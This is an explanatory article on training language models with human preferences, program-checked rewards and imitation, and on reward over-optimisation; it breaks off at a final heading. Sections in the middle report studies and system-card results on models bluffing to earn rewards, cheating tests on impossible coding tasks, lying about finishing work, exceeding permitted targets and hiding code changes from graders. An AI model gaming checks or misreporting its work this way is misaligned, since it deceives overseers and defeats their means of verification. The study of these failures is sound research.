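# Training AI on human preferences when there is no clear objective, and how this differs from checkable tasks and from imitation

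## Three ways to tell a model what to aim at

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of which of its outputs they like better. Developers use it mostly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and mostly for tasks that have no answer key. They also train most current models on tasks whose answers a program can check, and to reproduce what people have written. Each of these three methods gives the model something different to aim at, as three requests to the same model show.

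Suppose a user asks a model to prove a lemma, a small theorem used to prove a larger one. The right response is a valid proof. Validity does not depend on who reads the proof, and if the model writes it in a formal language, a program can check whether it is valid.

Then the user asks for a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died. Many letters would be acceptable and many would not, but there is no reference letter to compare them with. The closest thing to a correct letter is one that the people concerned find good. They may disagree, and the same reader may judge differently on another day.

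Finally, the user pastes in a few hundred messages from a particular person and asks how that person would answer a new one. The model should reply as the person would, even if the reply is incorrect or unpleasant. If the person is curt and misspells "definitely", the model should do the same. Because people answer the same message differently at different times, the full target is the range of replies the person might give and how often they would give each, rather than a single best reply.

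### Policy and reward

Researchers call the model in training a *policy* and write it π. For each prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y, and training changes these probabilities. The model answers by drawing one response from this distribution, so the same question can get different answers.

The *reward*, r(x, y), is a number assigned to a response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes some responses, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. This process is the same wherever the reward comes from. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) formulate training on human preferences and training on checkable answers as one problem with two different rewards. The reward is easy to obtain for the lemma, but somebody has to construct it for the letter.

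### From comparisons to a score

Few people could score a letter of condolence out of a hundred, but most can read two letters and pick the better one. Lambert illustrates this in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which two chatbots wrote in response to the same prompt. The prompt has no correct answer, but a reader can still prefer one poem. Lambert adds that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

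RLHF turns that ability into a reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first fine-tune a general language model on examples of good responses, which gives them the starting model, π_base. This model writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts, and human annotators mark which response they prefer in each pair. The developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to those choices so that it predicts which response people will prefer. Then they train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers still use human annotators, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers whose tasks include "preference selection".

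In 1952, Bradley and Terry published the statistical model for turning comparisons into scores. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites Christiano and colleagues (2017) and later work by Ziegler and colleagues for combining it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI applied this combination to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

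P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y'))

Here r(y) is short for r(x, y), with the prompt held fixed. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95, and a gap of −3 gives 0.05. The formula also works in reverse, so if 73 of 100 annotators choose letter B over letter A, the gap that fits their choices is about one point. The fit is the same whether the other 27 clicked carelessly or firmly preferred A. The assumption behind the formula can also be false for a whole population.

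Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until the annotators' choices look as probable as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the loss for a single comparison as log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))), where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one the annotator rejected. If the reward model scores the chosen response three points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.05. If it scores the chosen response three points lower, the loss is about 3.05, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit. Halpern and colleagues note that the finished reward model must also generalize to new responses, to new prompts, and from the annotators who took part to a broader population of users.

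The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing, and a score by itself has no meaning. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public collections of human comparisons. In one collection, the preferred responses averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In another, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The gaps are similar, at about five points and about four, even though the levels are far apart, and Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the collections by their levels.

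### Training the policy against the score

With a reward in hand, the obvious move would be to train the policy for the highest score it can get. RLHF in its classic form adds a charge. The policy should maximise

expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The expected reward is the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each response the policy writes, we divide its probability under π by its probability under π_base and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. If training has made a response eight times as likely, the penalty for that response is λ times log 8, or about 2.08λ.

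Training penalizes moving away from the starting model because that model is already useful. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the starting model as a strong baseline that already encodes prior knowledge and safe behaviour, so the penalty controls how much the preference data can change it.

This objective has an exact solution:

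π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the formula multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is a constant minus λ · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. Training of this kind "reweights the reference distribution according to the estimated reward" (*Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, 2026).

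The example of the two letters shows how λ affects training. There, 73 of 100 readers prefer B, so the reward gap is one point. If π_base writes only A and B, equally often, then the policy trained with λ = 10 writes B about 52 per cent of the time, barely more than before. With λ = 1 it writes B 73 per cent of the time, which happens to match the vote. With λ = 0.25 it writes B 98 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.1 it writes A about once in 20,000 tries. The readers' opinions are the same in all four cases, but a smaller λ means stronger optimisation, which can turn a moderate preference into a nearly certain choice.

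The policy still depends on the starting model. If π_base wrote B only once for every thousand A's, the policy would write B about 0.3 per cent of the time with λ = 1 and 96 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1. A response that π_base could never write keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. Halpern and colleagues use the same formula to warn that when optimisation is strong, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability, so mistakes that looked minor in the reward model can have large effects on the policy.

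(Notation varies here. Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of λ, so their large β is a small λ. Many other papers write β for λ itself.)

Developers can't compute π* directly for a language model, because the rescaling step runs over every possible text. They approximate it instead, often with proximal policy optimisation, which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model in small steps. Another method, direct preference optimisation, uses the formula for the exact solution to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

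The values of λ in use can be very small. Chang and colleagues set it to 0.001 when they trained their model to search the web, in a stage where a language model graded the answers. Even this small penalty limited the rise in the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its output is. Entropy rose from 0.72 to 0.94 with the penalty and to 1.12 without it. Yin and colleagues set λ to zero in their experiments, which leaves the number and size of the training steps as the main limit on how far the policy moves. These settings are hard to compare across projects because the solution depends on the ratio r/λ, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten.

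### Rewards that a program computes

The lemma needs no annotators and no reward model. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic form of a *verifiable reward*, which is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to a reference answer, allowing for differences of format, and 0 otherwise. Any deterministic check can supply the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics (with the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle among the checkers), code that must pass tests, database look-ups for factual questions, and games with a winner. For C++ programming tasks, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compiles the model's code, runs it against tests for that problem, and gives 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It avoids the errors that come from predicting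 what people will like. The check can still fall short of the goal, and a model can exploit that. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that passing the public tests is necessary for a program to be correct but not sufficient.

### Imitation

Neither a checker nor a popularity score describes the target for the reply in another person's voice. The direct approach is *imitation learning*, which trains the model on what people wrote so that it writes the same way. Language models get most of their ability this way, in a long first stage called pre-training. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. After trillions of repetitions, the model's probabilities resemble how often writers continue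 such texts in each possible way, because the training loss is lowest when the two agree.

Imitation produces a policy directly, without using a reward. It also treats variety differently from RLHF. Suppose someone answers invitations with "ok" six times in ten and with a chatty paragraph the other four. An imitator should give both replies in those proportions, whereas a policy trained against a score with a small λ would almost always send whichever reply scored higher.

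Developers then repeat the same next-token training on a smaller scale, using prompts and good responses. This is supervised fine-tuning, which produces π_base in RLHF. Chang and colleagues used 9.01 million such examples. Only the assistant's side of each conversation counted towards the loss, so the model learned to imitate 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens. The penalty in the RLHF objective therefore discourages the model from moving away from π_base, which was itself trained by imitation.

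The text that models learn to imitate is no longer only what people wrote. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, the largest trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and pipelines that produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. Several of the collections that Chang and colleagues used contain responses by other language models. A model trained on such data imitates a mixture of people and machines, which matters little when it is proving lemmas but more when it is meant to sound like a particular person.

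### One model, all three

Current models usually go through all three kinds of training. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that after pre-training, demonstrations teach form, preferences teach taste, and program-checked rewards teach judgement. In *Rufus-Air*, the model first imitates examples, then trains with verifiable rewards for reasoning and code, then on instruction-following and tool use, and finally with RLHF. Chang and colleagues explain the order by how easily a model can game each reward. The learned reward model is the easiest to game, so it comes last, when the model has the least time to exploit it. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent, as judged by another language model.

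Other developers combine verifiable rewards and preference training differently. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with verifiable rewards first and RLHF as a separate stage afterwards. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, it ran the two together and sent each response to either a checker or a reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) kept simple rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify, but for the rest it replaced the usual reward model, which gives a single score, with a language model that grades responses using written criteria. This method needs only a small set of human annotations.

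The methods also overlap in what they teach, more than the division into form, taste and judgement suggests. Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small model with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts, varying only the prompts and the reward. The starting model solved 71.6 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. Training on mathematics with a checker raised this to 79.8 per cent, and training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model and no answer key raised it to 79.2. Yin and colleagues suspect that a strong reward model encodes something about correctness, which is plausible because people tend to prefer right answers to wrong ones. Transfer from mathematics to chat was much weaker. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, again with a language model as judge, the copy trained with the checker won 29.9 per cent of its comparisons and the copy trained on chat won 61.2.

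## What makes a task checkable

A proof of a lemma is easy to reward because a program can check whether it is valid. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), which sets out rules for writing test tasks for AI models, calls a task verifiable when a program will almost certainly accept correct solutions and catch errors.

Let c(x, y) be 1 if response y is a correct answer to prompt x and 0 if it is not, and let v(x, y) be 1 if the checker passes the response and 0 if it fails it. The checker errs if it passes a wrong answer (v = 1 when c = 0) or fails a right one (v = 0 when c = 1). A task is checkable to the extent that a program can keep both errors rare. This definition assumes that c exists. Nobody can measure how often a checker for condolence letters passes a wrong letter, because beyond the obvious failures no fact determines which letters are wrong.

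*Good Benchmarks* also gives a rough test of whether a task description specifies what counts as correct. Two experts each write a checker from the description. If every answer that passes one checker would also pass the other, the description is complete. "Make this game more fun" would fail this test, since the two experts would probably write different checkers.

### Wei's five conditions

Many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku can take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. Jason Wei discusses this difference in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* and notes that some tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

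Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as pass or fail them.

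Developers can run many training steps on a task that meets these conditions, and the model learns a lot from each step. Most popular benchmarks meet only the first four, because their answers are either right or wrong. Wei points out that averaging over many examples turns these pass-or-fail results into a graded score.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can quickly mark an answer to a competition mathematics problem, and with good test cases, a computer can check a program that would be tedious to read. Somebody has to write the key or the tests, but after that each check takes almost no effort.

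Wei calls the first condition "objective truth" but defines it as agreement, and people can agree on something false. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that expert judgement of research is often unreliable.

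### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ask whether AI agents could take over AI safety research. They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. *Fuzzy* tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

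Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost everyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even though hardly anyone could write down exact criteria for deciding. Developers can therefore pay people to label many photographs and use the labels as an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term *hard to supervise* for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

The word "flawed" implies that there is a right answer people can miss. Writing a condolence letter is a fuzzy task, but readers who disagree about the letter are not necessarily mistaken. The distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks therefore does not explain why a particular task is hard to check, and there are at least four possible reasons.

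### Four obstacles to checking

A task may have a right answer that takes a lot of work to check. A long proof in ordinary mathematical prose is either valid or not, but an expert may need weeks to find out which. More money or better preparation makes checking easier. For example, writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean takes the author more work, but a program can then check it in seconds.

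Some tasks can be checked only after a long delay. A forecast of the world's population in 2045 will be easy to check in 2045, but that is too late for training a model today. Developers can instead train on old questions with known outcomes, as long as the model hasn't read about those outcomes. A single outcome is also weak evidence of forecasting skill. If a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good, so it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

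Sometimes a correct answer exists, but people consistently misjudge it in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues cite compelling but false mathematical proofs written by current models. Adding reviewers helps if their mistakes are random, but not if they tend to make the same mistake. Suppose each of 100 independent reviewers has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a particular false proof. A majority will accept it about 97 per cent of the time, so the panel does worse than a single reviewer.

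Finally, there may be no single right answer. Two readers may carefully read the same two poems about a goldfish and prefer different ones. Paying them more, waiting ten years or correcting their biases might not make them agree, and even if they did agree, that would not show that one of them had been wrong.

The proof, the forecast and the poem each fit one of these descriptions fairly well, but a research agenda fits all four. It is costly to carry out, its results come late, and whole fields can back the wrong idea, as physicists did with the aether. Two agendas may also have different aims, such as curing a rare disease or slightly improving the treatment of a common one, in which case there may be no fact about which is better. So it works better to sort the separate questions within a task than to sort whole tasks. Even a poem raises some questions with definite answers, such as whether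 a sonnet has fourteen lines, and developers use such questions when they grade open-ended work against lists of criteria.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the same institute's alignment team, gives a more optimistic view of some fuzzy tasks. It may be hard to judge whether a research idea is good, but if the idea is meant to improve AI models, researchers can eventually check it against the models' benchmark scores. The note also describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect in patients. For research on controlling very powerful AI, the direct test would be to deploy the system and see whether it causes a catastrophe, so there is a true answer but no safe way to check it directly.

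### Program-checked rewards are proxies too

A verifiable reward is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what developers want. Tests can miss bugs, and a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If a user translates a lemma into Lean incorrectly, the model can get full reward for proving the wrong statement.

Rewards that compare a final answer with a reference answer ignore how the model got there. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets a reward of 1, while an otherwise sound solution with a slip in the last line gets 0. *Good Benchmarks* makes it a rule to grade the outcome, not the process. That makes sense for testing whether a model can get a job done, but in training, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning, and the algorithm reinforces both.

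### When a reward for correct answers leads to bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a subtler problem in *Honesty Is a Race*. Suppose a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program can run the function to check that it does. It can also answer "correct", but testing can't confirm that answer, since tests can expose a bug but can't rule one out. If the reward is based on tests and they miss a function's bug, the false answer "correct" always earns the reward, while the honest answer "buggy" earns it only if the model finds a working counterexample.

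In the experiments, the model received a reward of b for answering "correct", r for answering "buggy" with a valid counterexample, and nothing for an invalid one. If its counterexamples are valid with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy function earns pr on average, while bluffing by answering "correct" earns b. Training should then preserve honesty when pr/b is greater than 1. One of the two code models started with p = 0.735, so with b = 1, r had to be greater than about 1.36.

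Bottman and Oblomkov ran their main experiments in Datalog, a simple logic language, because they could generate problems at will and check every answer exactly. The model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. A third setting used school mathematics problems and gave the model a fixed reward for saying "I don't know". In each setting, they measured honesty as the share of new problems on which the model answered honestly when it could have bluffed.

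As a control, they replaced the checker with a rule that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's chance of producing a valid answer. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's average reward rose as the model improved.

Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, meaning that it ended with honesty at or below 20 per cent. When pr/b was slightly below 1, the result depended on whether the model improved before bluffs replaced its honest attempts. On the easier Datalog problems, with pr/b at 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker and then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent, but it collapsed in all four lottery runs.

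The simple threshold leaves out the functions that really are correct. Training on those also makes the answer "correct" more likely, and the effect spills over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ for this spillover, so that a training step makes the model more honest when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the model's current success rate, weighted towards problems where it still gives both answers. The spillover is large at first and then fades, which explains why honesty on code fell almost to zero in runs just above the threshold before rising again.

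Spillover also works in the other direction, so raising the reward for honest answers does not always help. With pr/b at 3, the two code models called correct programs correct only 45 and 52 per cent of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov had more success when they started with a high reward and cut it once the model had become good at the task. On the harder Datalog problems, this kept honesty at 67 per cent or more in three runs with a final ratio of 0.92. In runs that started at that ratio, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and ended no higher than 47 per cent.

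The models were small, and Bottman and Oblomkov built the flaw into the reward on purpose. They had hidden tests that would have exposed every buggy function, but they left those tests out of the reward so that each buggy function would represent one whose bug the tests miss. In Datalog the model can prove either answer, so they could also reward only answers with a valid proof. Under that reward, honesty stayed between 90 and 99.5 per cent. There is often no practical way to prove ordinary code correct, so the unverified answer has to receive some reward or the model would never give it.

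### Cheating on impossible tasks

The problem is worse on tasks that a model can't solve. Suppose a model's answers to a programming task are correct 10 per cent of the time, wrong but able to pass the tests 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise fail the tests. Training with λ = 0.1 removes nearly all the failing answers, according to the formula π* ∝ π_base · exp(r/λ). This is a large improvement, although about 9 per cent of the final answers are wrong ones that pass. But if the model never solves the task and 1 per cent of its answers pass anyway, the same training makes those wrong answers more than 99 per cent of the output, because no other answers are rewarded.

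Real training covers many tasks at once, so this calculation shows only the direction of the pressure. But Bowkis and colleagues report that models misbehave more on harder tasks. They cite two results from coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of samples.

The first figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reports the results, including those from a second run in which the models were told not to cheat. Opus 4.7 and the previous version, Opus 4.6, both cheated 45 per cent of the time by default. The instruction lowered the rate to 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.7, but only to 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

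The second figure appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card and comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. On the same task, GPT-5.4 lied in 7 per cent of samples and GPT-5.3 Codex in 10 per cent. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. The two companies' figures can't be compared directly because one counts attempts to cheat and the other false reports.

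Results also depend heavily on how a task is scored. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception lowered the older GPT-5's deception rate on the impossible coding task from 57 to 2.1 per cent. Cheating can distort measures of ability too. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the evaluation group METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks of either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

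These tests deliberately put models in situations that encourage cheating, so they don't represent ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that on real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25 per cent of cases. Developers can also reduce the rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a newer test that uses difficult or impossible tasks to measure how often a model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

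### Repairing a checker

Researchers could measure all this because whether an answer solves one of these tasks is a matter of fact. If a model's answer passes the tests for an impossible task, something has gone wrong, whatever anyone thinks of the answer. A developer can find out how the answer passed and fix the flaw that allowed it. For example, if a program passes every test and then crashes on a leap day, the developer can add a test for leap days.

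Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that in some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the automated grader so that its work would pass. Anthropic later gave records of these sessions to models and asked them to summarise the work, without asking about the hidden changes. It could score the summaries because it knew which changes had been hidden. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2 per cent of the time.

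*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that repairs can still go wrong. Suppose an answer to a mathematics problem must be correct and must appear in a box, and one checker looks only for the box. A developer might monitor this checker by measuring how well its scores separate the model's successes from its failures. But once the model has learned to box nearly every answer, most of the remaining failures are wrong answers in boxes, which the checker gives the same score as successes.

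If q is the share of failures that do have a box, even a perfect checker scores only 1 − q/2 on this measure, where 1 is the top score and 0.5 is chance. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 during training, which would have lowered a perfect checker's score from 0.92 to 0.52. The actual checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, though it was still 99.5 per cent accurate on answers without a box. A developer who responded to the falling score by retraining the checker on the model's latest answers could make it worse, because hardly any of those answers lack a box. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each checker on examples of the failure it should catch, and keeping such examples in its training data.

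That remedy works because anyone can check whether an answer has a box. If a reward model and a reader prefer different condolence letters, a developer can ask more readers, but their votes only show which letter is more popular.

### Where progress is fastest

According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), AI has made discoveries fastest where checking is formal, automated and needs few resources, as in mathematics, code and algorithm design. A recent example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The research group Epoch AI tracks scores on these problems. Its *Claude Opus 4.7* page compares four leading models released between February and April 2026, and the best of them scored 59 per cent. The page now gives the best score of any model as 100 per cent.

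Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, explains the pattern much as Wei does. Developers can train directly on tasks they can verify. For everything else, they have to either hope that the skills carry over or use weaker methods such as imitation. Yin and colleagues found weak transfer from mathematics to chat, which fits this explanation.

Some of the apparent gap in progress between checkable and uncheckable tasks may come from measurement, because progress is easiest to measure on tasks people can check. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses METR's best-known estimate, that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR found broadly similar rates across nine benchmark domains, but all nine have some way of scoring an answer, so these results can't show whether models have improved more slowly at writing poems.

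Checkable tasks also differ a lot in how well AI does on them. *Messier* (2026) collects results from many agent benchmarks, each with some kind of verifier, and sorts them into five groups. The best results rose in all five between 2024 and 2026, but enterprise workflows remained the lowest at 0.57. Epoch AI lists a best score of only 79 per cent on a set of chess puzzles, even though chess is about as checkable as a task can be. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, but checkability alone is a poor guide to how soon that will happen.

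The best evidence against a sharp divide between checkable and uncheckable tasks comes from a task that is hard to verify. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models, released over three years, the same piece of research to reproduce. A fine-grained measure showed steady progress years before the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The experiment shows that a task can look uncheckable because models are still bad at it. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automated check would have had nothing to grade. But the experiment covered only one task, with no checkable task for comparison, so it can't show that the two kinds improve equally fast.

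## When the measure is wrong but the objective is real

Whether a robot has handed over a can of soda is a matter of fact, whatever its software predicts. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that generates several possible movements at each step. A second program, the verifier, predicts the outcome of each movement and scores it, and the robot makes the highest-scoring movement. The researchers made the verifier less accurate by adding random errors of around 10 centimetres to its predicted object positions. The robot then completed the handover in 5 of 10 attempts when it chose from 5 movements at a time, but in only 1 of 10 when it chose from 75.

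This was one of the worst cases. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error, going from one candidate movement to 75 still raised the share of safely completed tasks from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent. With an accurate verifier, it rose to 49.8 per cent, so the errors removed about half of the possible improvement.

The verifier's score is a proxy, and the true objective is a safe handover. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which more optimisation still raises the proxy score but worsens performance on the true objective. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which comes from Charles Goodhart's observation about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it scores worse on new examples of the same task. An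 over-optimised model scores well on new examples too, but the score no longer tracks what the developers wanted.

### Selecting by a flawed score

Suppose the true quality V of a model's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 99 per cent of responses, the proxy equals V. The other 1 per cent contain a flaw that adds 10 points to the proxy, such as a stock phrase that the reward model overrates. Flawed responses are, on average, as good as the rest. The proxy ranks 99 per cent of random pairs correctly, which is excellent by the usual test.

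Now keep only the responses with the highest proxy scores:

| Responses kept | Share with the flaw | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 2% | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 2.62 | 1.62 |
| Top 5% | 20% | 3.72 | 1.72 |
| Top 2% | 50% | 6.33 | 1.33 |
| Top 1% | nearly 100% | 10.0 | about 0 |

At first, a stricter cut mostly removes bad responses, so quality rises. Almost all the flawed responses remain because of their extra 10 points, and they make up a growing share of what is left. Quality peaks at around the top 5 per cent. Beyond that point, a stricter cut removes unflawed responses that are better than the average of those it keeps. In the top 1 per cent, nearly every response is there because of its flaw, whatever its quality, so average quality falls back to 0 even though the proxy score has risen throughout.

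Quality recovers under an even stricter cut. It averages 1.75 in the top 0.1 per cent, because every remaining response has the same 10-point bonus and the proxy ranks them correctly against one another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that an error does no harm if it adds the same amount to every response. The harm depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. True quality can therefore follow several paths, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline.

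The method of optimisation matters too. RLHF has no cut-off. Under its exact solution, π* ∝ π_base · exp(r/λ), the 10-point bonus makes all flawed responses more likely by the same factor, whether they are good or bad, so training still favours quality as strongly as before. Average true quality in this example is exactly 1/λ. With λ = 1, more than 99 per cent of responses have the flaw, but their average quality rises from 0 to 1. This no longer holds if the flaw is related to quality. If flawed responses were also three points worse on average, the same training would lower average quality to about −1.75.

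### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The classic measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's score and used the gold model to measure the result.

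They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer, so the policy itself needs no further training. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses gives d of about 2.4. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

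best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the whole gain is lost at twice the best distance. The curve for reinforcement learning returns to zero at about 2.7 times the best distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

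Larger reward models had a smaller b, so over-optimisation hurt them less. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not give a higher gold score at the same distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

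Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) supports this explanation. When its method lowered the scores of unfamiliar responses, best-of-n selection kept improving as n grew. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall if the noise is normally distributed and independent of quality, because real quality would then still rise, only more slowly than the proxy. If noise and quality vary equally, every two points gained on the proxy bring one point of real quality.

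*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it when the reward came from written grading criteria.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much the preference data limits the gain. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

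√min(log M, K)

A developer who allows a divergence much larger than log M therefore risks over-optimisation with no prospect of a larger gain. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from 2.5 to 3.6. In the experiments, log M fitted the results almost as well as its square root, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly. Aouad and colleagues left a test with human preferences to future work.

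### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

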